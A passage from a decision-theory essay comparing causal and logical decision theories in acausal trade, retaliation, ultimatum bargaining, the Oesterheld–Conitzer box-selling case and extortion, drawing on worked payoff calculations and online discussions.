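If both agents are cooperators, there are ten paperclips. But Stapley can't know whether Clippy is running, so it would have made them even if Clippy had never been turned on. The subtracted term is therefore also 10, and p′ is 0. If both are defectors, Clippy makes one paperclip, which wouldn't exist without it, so the subtracted term is 0 and p′ is 1. Since 1 is better than 0, Clippy defects, and Stapley defects for the same reason. By the original measure, each of them has gone from 10 to 1.

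One commenter objected that this is trivial, because anyone who can rewrite the payoffs can make agents defect. Armstrong replied that he doesn't subtract the 10 by hand. The formula removes whatever the agent would gain from an acausal trade, even if the designer doesn't know what that gain is, and keeps what the agent achieves by its own actions. This is a good answer, because an act with only causal effects can't change what would have happened if the agent had never run. For such acts the subtracted term is constant, so p′ ranks the agent's options exactly as p does. The term varies only when the agent's choice is linked to someone else's non-causally.

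A commenter also worried that an agent rewarded for its own impact would replace other paperclip makers with its subordinates to take credit for their output. Armstrong thought his formula avoided this, and it seems to. If another factory would have made ten paperclips without Clippy, the subtracted term is ten, and Clippy gains nothing by taking over the factory and making the same ten. Others asked how to define the event X without first defining what counts as Clippy. Armstrong suggested a physical event, such as a button press that very rarely fails to start the machine.

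The most serious objection is that trading partners might be able to tell whether the agent exists. Suppose that if Clippy were never turned on, Stapley would find out with probability d and make no paperclips. The expected number of paperclips without Clippy is then 10(1 − d), so p′ is 10d when both cooperate and still 1 when both defect. Cooperation gives the higher p′ once d exceeds 0.1, so the barrier fails. The barrier is therefore quite fragile when a deal is worth ten times what the agent could make alone, and the threshold for d falls as the gains from trade grow.

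The barrier also works only for certain goals, such as Clippy's, where paperclips count towards p even if Clippy never exists. If an agent wants money for itself and would have none if nobody ever turned it on, the subtracted term is 0 whatever anyone else does. An LDT agent with the modified goal therefore still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the million reaches it only if it is running. The barrier also has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma between near-copies, where each program wants points only for itself. So an agent with Armstrong's goal isn't equivalent to a CDT agent.

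Where the barrier does work, an agent would normally keep it. Suppose Clippy considers changing its goal from p′ back to p, and knows that Stapley will make the same decision about its own goal. If both changed back, they would trade and there would be ten paperclips. But Clippy judges the change by its current goal, p′, under which those ten are worth nothing because Stapley would have made them anyway, while keeping p′ is worth 1. An agent that started with p would be just as reluctant to adopt p′, because it would get one paperclip instead of ten. The designer therefore has to install the barrier at the beginning.

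This makes the design more stable than CDT in the simple case. A CDT agent replaces its procedure because another one would serve its existing goals better, whereas Armstrong's agent doesn't want what the trade would give it. But it would give up the barrier if someone rewarded it for doing so. Suppose Stapley could read Clippy's code and made ten paperclips only for an agent whose goal was p. Those paperclips would then depend on Clippy's being turned on and rewriting itself. Under p′, rewriting itself would be worth 10 and staying as it is would be worth 1, so Clippy would change its goal to p.

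## When would policy-sensitive agents retaliate, and whom would it deter?

Stapley could get Clippy to change its goal by rewarding the change. Other agents might try to get the same result with threats. If policy-sensitive agents made life hard enough for CDT agents, designers might stop building them, and CDT agents that can edit themselves might become another kind of agent. But carrying out a threat usually has some downside for the agent that made it, and a threat can only influence those who anticipate it.

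### A proposal to defect against everyone

The idea comes up in the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a short outline of TDT. Wei Dai described a game there in which a designer seems to do best by submitting a CDT agent. Omega has built two AI systems that follow TDT and can't modify themselves. One's goal is to make paperclips and the other's is to make staples. The designer submits a third player, and Omega shows that player's source code to the first two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma once, without telling them whom they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

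Suppose the designer submits a CDT player. A TDT player that Omega picks is equally likely to face the other TDT player, which will make the same choice, or the CDT player, which will defect. Cooperating yields 2.5 on average and defecting yields 1, so the TDT players cooperate. The CDT player therefore gets 6 whenever Omega picks it, while a TDT player in its place would have gotten 5. Wei Dai concluded that the designer should submit a CDT player even if the designer follows TDT.

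Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the TDT players decided to defect unconditionally whenever the designer submitted a CDT player, "in order to give you an incentive to submit a TDT player". The CDT player would then get 1, so a designer who foresaw this would submit a TDT player and get 5. He didn't claim that TDT agents would do this.

The policy is a gamble for Omega's players. When picked, they get 5 if it changes the designer's mind and 1 if it doesn't, compared with 2.5 without the policy. If the policy succeeds with probability s, they get 5s + (1 − s) on average, which is more than 2.5 when s is above 37.5 per cent.

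It isn't clear that the designer would give way. Wei Dai replied that if the designer follows TDT, the game has at least two equilibria. In one, the designer submits a CDT player and Omega's players tolerate it. In the other, they would defect against a CDT player, so the designer submits a TDT player. He asked how anyone could choose between them, then tried to rule out the threat by changing the game so that Omega builds its players after the designer has finished and tells them only about the submitted code. They then wouldn't know that there is a designer to influence. Yudkowsky answered that they might infer it from the code. He thought the CDT player was a distraction, because the real decision to defect was the designer's.

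Yudkowsky compared the CDT player to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If nobody wrote the "D", TDT players should go on cooperating as long as they rarely meet the cardboard, and the cardboard will do well without being rational. But if somebody wrote it because they expected TDT players to put up with it, those players have a reason to prove the expectation wrong. He also doubted that submitting a CDT player could be good advice for everyone, because if it were always the sensible choice, there would be no TDT players to exploit, except any that Omega had made specially.

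### Designers, self-modifying agents and mutants

The commenter cousin_it answered with a case close to that of the cardboard without an author. In two parallel universes, a child is born into a large population of TDT agents. In one, the child is Alice, who follows TDT. In the other, the child is Bob, who looks like everyone else but follows CDT because of a random mutation. Both play many one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with neighbours who don't know which kind of agent they are facing. Bob does better than Alice, and nobody chose to make him a CDT agent. Cousin_it asked what would keep the number of Bobs small.

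A threat can't prevent a mutation, because mutations happen regardless of how the neighbours will treat the child. Suppose the neighbours carry out the proposal anyway and defect against everyone once Bob exists. With the payoffs used here (3, 2, 1 and 0), their own payoff roughly halves, from almost 2 per game to 1. Bob also gets 1, so he loses his advantage. Selection then stops increasing his descendants' share of the population but doesn't reduce it, and each new mutation adds more agents like them.

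To reduce Bob's share, the other agents have to treat him worse than they treat each other, so they must be able to recognise him. If they can, refusing to cooperate with him is enough. Bob gets 1 per game while they get about 2, and his line dies out even though nobody in it ever responded to a threat. In the three-player game in *Decision Theory Paradox* (2011), where the payoffs are children, CliqueBots displace DefectBots this way.

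A CDT agent that can rewrite itself does respond to incentives, as long as others judge it by its new code. Agents that want to convert CDT agents should therefore forgive those that have rewritten themselves.

Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which the agent tempted to rewrite itself follows TDT. This agent is the outside player, which now plays for itself. Omega's two players read its code and move first, and it learns their move before choosing. If it followed CDT, it would defect whatever they did, so they would take its defection as given and cooperate for the sake of their games with each other. The TDT agent would therefore like to turn itself into a CDT agent before they read its code. Omega's players could resolve to defect if it does this, and it could resolve to rewrite itself anyway.

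Yudkowsky thought the rewriting was irrelevant, since any reason for a TDT agent to become a defector should also be a reason for it simply to defect. Wei Dai replied that rewriting disguises the agent, because Omega's players see the code only after any rewriting. They can't distinguish a former TDT agent from one that has always followed CDT, so they would have to defect against both. If Omega mostly picks outsiders who started out with CDT, that threat isn't very credible, because carrying it out would mainly ruin games with agents it could never have influenced. On Wei Dai's payoffs, defecting against both is a bad policy if more than 62.5 per cent of outsiders would follow CDT regardless, even if it deters all the others.

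Another participant thought that such disguises might benefit only a few agents before they stop working. If many agents might imitate CDT agents, others will suspect any CDT agent they meet of being an imitator and will be less willing to tolerate it.

### When the target stands out, and when it doesn't

How much agents lose by retaliating depends heavily on whether they know whom they are facing. In the tournament with 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent, suppose a designer is about to submit the hundredth player. The table gives the totals for each way the LDT agents could respond to a CDT player, and the last row gives the totals if the designer submits an LDT player instead.

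| What happens | Each of the 99 LDT agents gets | The entrant gets |
|---|---|---|
| They cooperate with everyone | 196 | 297 |
| They defect only against the CDT player | 197 | 99 |
| They defect against everyone | 99 | 99 |
| The designer submits an LDT player | 198 | 198 |

If the LDT agents can tell which opponent is the CDT player, they should defect against it. Each of them gains a point, and the CDT player loses 198. Since withholding cooperation from an identified defector benefits them, they would do it even if no designer were paying attention. It is also a strong deterrent, because a designer who expects it will submit an LDT player and get 198 instead of the 99 a CDT player would get.

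If they know only that a CDT player is somewhere in the field, as in Wei Dai's game, they must treat all their opponents alike. Defecting against everyone pays off only if it was very likely to change the designer's mind. If s is the chance that it does, each LDT agent expects

198s + 99(1 − s)

from the policy, compared with 196 from cooperating regardless. The policy is at least as good only if s is 97/99 or more, which is about 98 per cent.

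The figure is so high because a single CDT player lowers each LDT agent's score by only 2 points out of 198, while general defection lowers it by another 97. The required chance of success is lower in a smaller tournament. With N LDT agents and one entrant, it is at least (N − 2)/N, which is 80 per cent for ten LDT agents and 50 per cent for four. It also falls if one threat influences several designers at once. Suppose there are 80 LDT agents and 20 designers, who will either all give way or all submit CDT players. An LDT agent gets 158 by tolerating the CDT players, 99 by defecting against everyone and 198 if the threat works. The threat then needs only about a 60 per cent chance of success.

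Yudkowsky suggested something like this, though he said he was highly unsure about it. TDT agents might set a "minimum cooperator frequency threshold" so that they all start defecting if any group of noticeable size does. With the payoffs here, they would stop cooperating anyway once fewer than half of the agents cooperated, so the threat would be to stop sooner, perhaps at 80 per cent.

One weakness of the threshold is that a designer acting alone will rarely push the population across it. If a field of 100 already has 10 CDT players, an eleventh can join safely. Designers who see their choices as correlated will consider what happens if they all submit CDT players, and this may deter them. Designers who themselves follow CDT will each count only the effect of their own entry, so the threshold deters them least reliably.

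Against mutants, the threshold only makes cooperation end sooner. In the hidden population that starts with 1 per cent CDT agents, LDT agents with a threshold of 80 per cent stop cooperating after eight generations instead of eleven, when they make up 76 per cent of the population instead of 36. They keep a larger share but lose three generations of cooperation, which is worthwhile only if they care more about their numbers than about what each of them earns.

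### Paying to punish

Suppose that in costly punishment the punisher loses c and the target loses h. If the LDT agents can always identify the CDT player, punishment adds no useful deterrence, because withholding already makes a CDT player the worse choice for the designer. Punishment can help deter if they recognise the CDT player only some of the time.

Suppose each LDT agent has a 40 per cent chance of spotting the CDT player and never suspects anyone else. If those that spot it merely defect, the CDT player gets 2.2 per match on average, or 217.8 in total. That is more than the 198 an LDT player would get, so the designer isn't deterred. Suppose instead that those that spot it defect and also give up one point to take two from the CDT player (c = 1, h = 2). Its average then falls to 1.4 per match and its total to 138.6, so the designer does better to submit an LDT player.

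This is a much better gamble for the LDT agents than defecting against everyone. If they only withhold, each expects 196.4. If they also punish and the designer submits a CDT player anyway, each expects 196, because it pays the extra point 40 per cent of the time. If the threat works, each gets 198. So punishing pays if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of working. When q is the chance of spotting the CDT player, withholding alone deters a designer if q is above 1/2, and punishment deters one if q is above 1/(2 + h). The threat is worth making if its chance of success is greater than

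qc/(2 − q + qc)

These formulas also apply to mixed populations of mutants and designed agents. Suppose that every designer would respond to the threat, and that CDT players who arise by chance look the same as designed ones. The chance of success is then the proportion of would-be CDT players that come from designers. In the example above, punishment is worthwhile if more than a fifth of them come from designers. Defecting against everyone is worthwhile only if nearly all of them do, in which case almost none of them could be Bobs.

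Punishment can affect which agents multiply even if it deters nobody. Suppose nearly everyone follows LDT, and each punishment takes c = 1 from the punisher and h = 2 from the punished agent. LDT agents then need to spot only a quarter of CDT agents to earn as much as CDT agents do, compared with half if they don't punish. This is because LDT agents rarely meet a CDT agent to punish, while a CDT agent risks punishment in almost every encounter. But if LDT agents make up less than a third of the population, punishing makes their relative position worse.

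Mistakes also lower payoffs more when agents punish than when they withhold. If LDT agents wrongly suspect each other 10 per cent of the time, they average 1.9 when they meet if they respond by withholding, but 1.6 if they respond by punishing, because each sometimes loses by punishing and sometimes by being wrongly punished.

### Punishing what an agent does, and punishing what it is

So far the CDT player has suffered for defecting. Suppose instead that the designer follows CDT but submits FairBot, which cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate back. The LDT agents can identify FairBot, and we assume it can prove that they will cooperate whenever that is true. If they cooperate with it, each gets 198. If they defect because its designer follows CDT, FairBot defects too, so each of them gets 197 and FairBot gets 99. Defecting therefore loses each LDT agent a point, whereas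 it gained them a point against an identified CDT player.

They'd need some benefit to make up for that, and it's hard to see what the benefit could be. Even if they persuaded every such designer to submit an LDT player, those players would cooperate with them exactly as FairBot did. An agent that wants high payoffs cares how others behave towards it, so it has no reason to punish a decision theory that leads to the same behaviour. This is the main objection to the idea that LDT agents would band together against CDT agents just for being CDT agents.

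An agent can punish others for the decision algorithm they use. One commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagined Omega making everyone who subscribes to TDT watch the *Alien* films from the third one on. Omega can punish arbitrarily because it isn't competing for anything, but agents that need their payoffs to survive have less freedom to do so.

An agent's decision theory can still be useful evidence about its behaviour. Suppose an LDT agent learns only that its partner descends from a CDT agent, and that such partners are either FairBots or DefectBots. If v is the chance of a FairBot, cooperating is worth 2v and defecting is worth 1, so the LDT agent should defect unless v is at least one half. If the partner could show its code, the LDT agent would no longer need to judge it by its ancestry. Son-of-CDT would still have trouble, because it still ignores correlations that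 its rewrite didn't create. An agent that depends on one of those correlations has a reason to refuse to cooperate with it, however well it behaves elsewhere.

The objection also assumes that punishers choose their policy for its payoffs, but chance can produce punishers just as it produces Bobs. A commenter on *Decision Theory Paradox* described two rival copy-matchers, CliqueBotA and CliqueBotB, which defect against each other in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Whichever makes up more than half of the population takes over. The losing clique is just as cooperative as the winning one and loses only because it is outnumbered. Agents could likewise end up punishing CDT, or LDT, without ever having had a good reason to.

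### Whether retaliation needs coordination

Near-copies can retaliate jointly without an agreement or any other way of making sure that everyone does their share. If all 99 LDT agents run the same algorithm and know it, each treats its decision about punishing as the decision of all of them. It therefore compares a tournament in which all of them punish with one in which none do. It can't leave the punishing to the others, because they would make the same choice.

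Yudkowsky considered small groups of agents whose choices are correlated with each other but not with those of the wider population. Such a group can defect without making many others defect, and might also be able to leave punishment to the rest of the population. But he argued that an agent can't deliberately move from a large correlated group into a small one. If it tries to break the correlation by basing its choice on random noise, its near-copies do the same, because they share the reasoning that led to that decision.

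LDT agents may also want to use random noise to decide whether to punish. In the example with 40 per cent recognition, the designer is deterred if each agent that spots the CDT player punishes it slightly more than a quarter of the time. Near-copies can adopt this as a common policy, which reduces their losses from punishing by almost three quarters if the threat fails.

Agents that reason differently are in a much worse position. In the same example, a designer who expects 25 of the 99 to punish will submit an LDT player. Each additional punisher lowers the CDT player's expected total by only 0.8, so it will hardly ever be the one that changes the designer's mind. But it pays 0.4 on average whenever the designer goes ahead anyway. Each agent would rather be one of the 74 that aren't needed. If they all act on that preference, nobody punishes and the designer submits a CDT player. (If the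 threat were certain to work, being willing to punish would cost nothing, so the problem arises only when somebody might have to follow through.)

Withholding cooperation doesn't have this difficulty, because an agent that recognises a defector gains a point by defecting against it, whatever everyone else does. Many unconnected agents could therefore refuse to cooperate with the same CDT agent without coordinating, though it might look like an organised boycott.

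Selection also works against agents that punish. Among LDT agents that all withhold, those that also punish earn less than those that don't. The difference per encounter is c times the chance of meeting and spotting a CDT agent. If CDT agents make up 10 per cent of the population and LDT agents spot 40 per cent of them, the difference is 0.04 when c is 1. It shrinks as CDT agents become rarer, so punishers may persist long after most CDT agents are gone, but their share of the LDT agents gradually falls.

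Agents that read source code could refuse to cooperate with anyone who won't punish. But an agent that turns away a non-punisher that would have cooperated gets 1 instead of 2. Refusing is therefore another punishment that leaves the punisher worse off, and strangers have the same reason to leave it to someone else.

Even agents that decide as one group need a reason to punish. In *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a story about a bargaining game, agents of one kind ask whether they should all resist some bullies or all give in, and the answer is supposed to depend on how common each kind of agent is. The author admitted in a comment that the algebra didn't support resistance if encounters are random, as the story assumes. A reader replied that it does, once the group is large enough, if the agents care more about increasing their share of the population than about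 their payoffs in the current generation. Likewise, neighbours who want the most from today's games have no reason to punish Bob, even if they all decide together, but neighbours who care about later generations might.

### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Suppose the designer submits a CDT player anyway. Punishing the player can no longer prevent its submission, and still lowers the punisher's payoff by c. Philosophers argued about this problem at length during the Cold War, using nuclear retaliation as the example.

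In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagined someone who can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill many innocent people and do no good. Kavka held that it could be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. But a rational and good person who knows that retaliation would be wrong may be unable to intend it. They might then have a moral reason to corrupt themselves so that they could form the intention.

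A CDT agent has the same difficulty, though not for moral reasons. It may gain by convincing others that it will punish them, but it won't choose to punish once the threat has failed, and an opponent who can read its code will know that. To make the threat credible, it has to rewrite itself in advance into an agent that will punish. So LDT agents aren't the only ones that can retaliate when doing so leaves them worse off. A CDT agent with enough warning can bind itself to punish them, for purely causal reasons.

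In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that if adopting a policy of retaliation gives an agent the best prospects, it is rational to carry the policy out even when deterrence has failed. The agent accepted the risk of failure when it adopted the policy, and the policy included retaliating. He later gave up this view of failed threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compared how an agent fares by carrying out its plan with how it would have fared if it had never made one. Someone who keeps a promise after receiving the benefit is still better off than if they had never promised, but carrying out a failed threat leaves them worse off than if they had never threatened.

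David Lewis also disagreed with the earlier view. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), he accepts that an agent may do well to make itself into a retaliator, but denies that this makes the retaliation itself rational or right. He takes the same view of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

An updateless agent agrees with the younger Gauthier and carries out its policy even where it turns out badly. But the policy still has to be worth adopting, and that depends on whether other agents would respond to it. If all CDT agents were mutants, a policy of punishing them would deter none of them in any case the agent could have faced, and carrying it out would only leave the agent worse off. The agent would have no reason to adopt that policy, even though it could stick to it.

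Lewis also doubted that nuclear deterrence relied on a firm intention to retaliate. A country with a large arsenal might retaliate whatever it says or plans, and that possibility is frightening enough to deter an attack. The numbers above support this view if the harm is large. With 40 per cent recognition and a harm of 2, each LDT agent must punish a quarter of the CDT players it spots to deter a designer. If the harm is 50, punishing slightly more than 1 per cent of them is enough, so the LDT agents need only a small chance of acting against their own interests.

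A designer who is also policy-sensitive may be much harder to deter. Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that an agent shouldn't respond to most threats that others make because they predict it will give in, since responding makes such threats worth making. It should respond to offers it would like others to make, such as a trade that benefits both sides. A designer who took this advice would submit a CDT player even if Omega's TDT players had resolved to defect against everyone. The TDT players could then give up the threat or carry it out and do worse themselves, and the threat wouldn't have deterred the designer if the designer had predicted that they would give it up.

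A designer who follows CDT would have backed down, because CDT treats a credible threat as fixed and chooses the best response to it. So the threat to defect against everyone is most likely to work on causal reasoners who foresee it, and least likely to work on designers who reason as the threateners do. Yudkowsky had no theory of which side gets to commit first. He compared committing first to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, and said that, given his understanding at the time, he wouldn't try it in real life.

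## Who gains in bargaining and under threats?

A CDT agent that backs down from credible threats will also give way in ordinary bargaining, where the other side only wants money. This could harm CDT agents more than retaliation does, because profit is enough reason for other agents to exploit them.

### Holding out for $9.99

In a 2018 online discussion, Michael Cohen argued that a superintelligent AI system with the right goals would almost certainly turn out well even if it followed CDT. Yudkowsky replied that LDT agents could take nearly all the gains from any dealings with such a system. He gave the example of an ultimatum game over $10, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

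As the proposer, an LDT agent can offer a CDT responder one cent out of $10 and expect it to accept. Yudkowsky points out that the LDT agent also does well as the responder. It refuses anything less than $9.99, and a CDT proposer that predicts this offers $9.99, because keeping a cent is better than getting nothing. If two CDT agents take turns proposing, each averages $5. Against the LDT agent, a CDT agent gets one cent in both roles.

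The CDT agent could try to escape by building a successor that insists on an equal split. Yudkowsky answers that the LDT agent will still hold out for $9.99 from whatever the CDT agent builds. The CDT agent regards that refusal as a fact it can't change, so it expects a stubborn successor to get nothing and a compliant one to get a cent, and it builds the compliant one. The LDT agent holds out because it predicted this choice. Son-of-CDT pays in retro blackmail for much the same reason.

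Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could make itself unexploitable before any rival existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would already predict how a later LDT agent would treat its successor. But the CDT agent would have to be very sure of that prediction. Suppose it assigns probability k to later LDT agents judging the successor by its own code and settling for $5 if the successor insists on $5. Otherwise, they insist on $9.99 whatever they find. A stubborn successor then gets $5 × k on average, and a compliant one gets $0.01. The stubborn successor does better if k is above 0.2 per cent, so the CDT agent chooses a compliant one only if it is at least 99.8 per cent sure that LDT agents will insist on $9.99.

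LDT agents could allow for this by demanding less. If they demand D, a compliant successor keeps 10 − D, which is better than 5k as long as D is below 10 − 5k. They can therefore get nearly $9 when k is 20 per cent and nearly $7.50 when k is 50 per cent. The CDT agent still gets less than an equal split, but how much less depends on its confidence about agents that don't exist yet.

### Which agents count as successors?

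Cohen also doubted that LDT agents could say which agents they would treat this way. A CDT agent will consider every successor it could build and build one that LDT agents would treat fairly, if there is one. If there is none, LDT agents must mistreat every agent created since the first CDT agent. Cohen thought that at least one human had already followed CDT, so this would include everyone. He asked whether an LDT system would get one-cent offers from other LDT systems because its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT.

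Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, about as well defined as CDT itself. That only partly answers Cohen, since what a CDT agent builds depends on whom it expects to meet. A better answer may be that ancestry matters only if the maker would have responded to the prospect of a refusal. Holding out helps LDT agents when the maker foresees it and therefore builds a compliant successor. A maker that had never heard of LDT agents would have built the same successor anyway, so holding out against that successor would only lose a deal. LDT agents could apply this test without tracing a successor's whole ancestry, but they would have to know why its maker designed it as it did.

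Linda Linsefors, another participant, asked how they would find that out. The successor could hide its history, or at least leave others unsure about it. Suppose an LDT agent can't distinguish a disguised successor, which would give way if pressed, from agents that never accept less than half. If a fraction h of the agents that look this way would give way, the LDT agent gets $9.99h on average by holding out and $5 by settling. Holding out is worthwhile only if h is above about 0.5005, so the disguise works as long as most of these agents really would refuse less than half.

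Cohen's last reply was that the first sufficiently powerful AI system would prevent anyone from ever building a rival. If it couldn't, it wouldn't meet his standard for success, whatever its decision theory. His argument doesn't defend CDT as a way to bargain, since it assumes that the system has nobody to bargain with. Yudkowsky had already accepted that a CDT agent might be safe enough for a limited task if it considered only things close to it in space, time and probability, and couldn't freely modify itself.

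Yudkowsky's claim therefore requires that the LDT agent refuse to respond to the successor it actually meets, and that the CDT agent be nearly certain of this beforehand. Neither condition has much to do with LDT itself. Another CDT agent that had already bound itself to refuse anything below $9.99 would do just as well against a CDT proposer. The advantage of LDT agents is that they can keep to a refusal without binding themselves first.

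### Two boxes for sale

CDT agents can also lose money to someone who makes no demands. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer knows all of this.

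Whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, so he gets back 75 cents on average, 25 cents less than he paid. EDT and LDT agents see this and buy neither box.

A CDT buyer reasons that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first box, the second box or neither. The first box is full unless she predicted he would buy it, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, the second is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has at least a 50 per cent chance of being full. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has paid, he realises that it is probably empty.

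The seller doesn't have to be a good predictor. If she were right only 55 per cent of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead. The CDT buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

The seller's own decision theory doesn't matter either. A CDT seller could run this scheme against a CDT buyer, and she would do it for the profit even if nobody else cared how the buyer chose.

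In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday the buyer can pay 20 cents to avoid getting the offer on Tuesday. The CDT buyer foresees that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He loses money for certain, though he could have kept all of it by turning down both offers.

### What a causalist can say

If the seller can't predict how a coin lands, a buyer who tosses one to choose a box finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. A defender of CDT might therefore say that the buyer should toss a coin, but as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, CDT never strictly prefers this to buying whichever box seems more likely to be full. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes if she sees one. And if the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, she can predict its choice.

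Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the case is not too contrived to matter, because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists believe their theory gets right. People who build predictable agents, such as computer programs, would also need a theory that handles it.

Causalists have a better defence of the Monday payment. They already accept that an agent may pay to bind itself before a Newcomb predictor examines it and then act differently afterwards, so perhaps it's unsurprising that the Monday buyer and the Tuesday buyer disagree. However, in Newcomb's problem the predictor examines the agent between the two choices, while here the seller made her prediction before both, so the buyer has the same power over the boxes on Monday as on Tuesday.

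CDT could instead be modified so that the buyer chooses a whole plan on Monday. He then avoids the 20-cent fee, because turning down both offers is better than paying it. This doesn't help in the simpler version, where he makes only one choice. A more promising change is to let him consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by its expected value under the set least favorable to it. On one set the first box is probably empty and on another the second is, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better on every set. He still ignores logical correlation, so the box offer doesn't show that every agent that ignores it will lose money this way.

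An ordinary CDT agent that has warning can also protect itself by committing, before the seller examines it, to buy nothing. Without warning, experience may not help much. As long as the agent knows the rules, its probabilities for the two boxes always add up to at least 1, so it keeps buying and loses about $25 over a hundred offers. A simpler agent that only tracked its earnings from buying would stop buying.

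### Rocks with ultimatums

CDT agents lose in the ultimatum game because they respond to what others have already fixed. An agent that never responds to anyone can't lose this way. People who discuss these problems call such an agent a rock with an ultimatum written on it. The game of Chicken shows why it can do well. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight.

| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
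|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Drive straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two cars are driving towards each other, and one has a locked steering wheel. The other driver can see this and gets 1 if she swerves or 0 if she drives on, so she swerves. The driver with the locked wheel gets 3 because she can respond to him but he can't respond to her.

An LDT driver may swerve too. Mikhail Samin, discussing his post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, says that UDT and FDT agents swerve by default for a boulder if swerving doesn't lead to more boulders. As with the cardboard marked "D", it matters whether someone locked the wheel because they expected the other driver to swerve.

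This makes it hard to say what the right policy is. A commenter on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrates this with HawkBot, a program that always drives straight. If either player would swerve for HawkBot, the other wants to become HawkBot. But a player who refuses to swerve for HawkBot is more or less HawkBot already, and two of them crash.

A CDT agent's move depends on the other player's policy in some games but not in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defects whatever the other player's policy is. In Chicken, the best move depends on what the other driver does, so a CDT agent swerves if it sees that the other driver has locked their steering wheel.

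### The legend of the 9-bots

*Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* is a story about what rocks can do to a population. Agents meet in random pairs, and each names a number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, both agents get what they named. Otherwise they get nothing. At first everyone follows CDT, names 5 and gets 5. Then some rocks arrive, called 9-bots because they always name 9. A CDT agent that meets a 9-bot names 1, since that is the most it can get.

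CDT agents get 5 from each other and 1 from each 9-bot, so if x is their share of the population, they average 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The 9-bots get 9 from each CDT agent and nothing from each other, so they average 9x. The 9-bots spread until only a fifth of the population follows CDT. Everyone then averages 1.8, down from 5 when the whole population followed CDT.

A CDT agent called Funk-tunul then starts telling other CDT agents that she will name 9. They believe her and name 1. She still names 1 when she meets a 9-bot, so she averages 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. She therefore leaves almost one and a half times as many descendants as anyone else. Her descendants name 5 with each other and 9 with the remaining CDT agents, whom they gradually replace.

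One commenter objected that Funk-tunul wins by announcing her number first, although the story presents this as a victory for a different kind of reasoning. The objection seems right, because if she expects the other agent to name 1, naming 9 is also the best choice according to CDT. Any CDT agent could have thought of doing this.

Funk-tunul's descendants reason differently from CDT agents mainly in how they deal with the 9-bots. If they keep naming 1 against 9-bots after the last CDT agents have gone, they end up where the CDT agents did, as a fifth of the population with an average payoff of 1.8. If they all name 5 instead, the 9-bots get nothing and die out, and everyone left gets 5. Naming 5 against a 9-bot always lowers their own payoff in the current generation, but it can increase their numbers relative to the 9-bots quite early. When a tenth of the population still follows CDT, it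 does so once Funk-tunul's descendants make up about 7 per cent.

The 9-bots also need the CDT agents to recognise them. If the CDT agents couldn't tell whom they were facing, naming 5 would get them, on average, 5 times their share of the population, and naming 1 would get them 1. They would keep naming 5 as long as they made up more than a fifth of the population, and the 9-bots would get nothing. So a bully has to make sure its victims know about its demand, unlike a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, who gains from hiding.

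For the same reason, being good at prediction can be a disadvantage. Another commenter says that one version of UDT loses this game to a human because of "unintentional simulation". If the agent can't help working out that the human will name 9, it names 1. The human can't predict the agent in detail, but she only has to know that it will predict her choice and respond to it.

### Ordinary blackmail and purely acausal threats

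*Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over a trade. Suppose carrying out a threat would cost the victim $8 and the threatener $2. If it isn't carried out, they save $10 between them, and the ransom determines how they divide it. Unlike a trading partner, though, the victim would have been better off if the two had never met.

A threat is worth making only if the victim is likely enough to give in. If the threatener gains g when the victim pays and loses c by carrying out the threat, the chance of payment must be above c/(g + c). With a ransom of $6 and a loss of $2, it must be above 25 per cent. If the victim ignores all threats, the chance is zero, so the threatener gains nothing by making one.

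CDT agents give in to ordinary blackmail, as in the stock-market virus case, unless they have a reputation to protect or have bound themselves to refuse.

In a purely acausal threat, the threatener never contacts the victim. It harms something the victim values unless it predicts that the victim will work out that such a threatener might exist and comply. The victim can't physically affect that prediction, so a CDT agent thinks it would gain nothing by complying, and a threatener who can predict this has no reason to go ahead with the threat. A policy-sensitive agent has to consider whether its compliance is linked to the prediction, and if it reasons badly, it may become worth threatening.

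Ignoring acausal considerations protects a CDT agent from purely acausal threats but leaves it exposed to causal ones. A threat can be causal even if the threatener doesn't exist yet. If a future agent will inspect records of what the victim did and act on them, complying now causally affects what that agent does, so a CDT agent that takes the threat seriously may comply.

### Racing to commit

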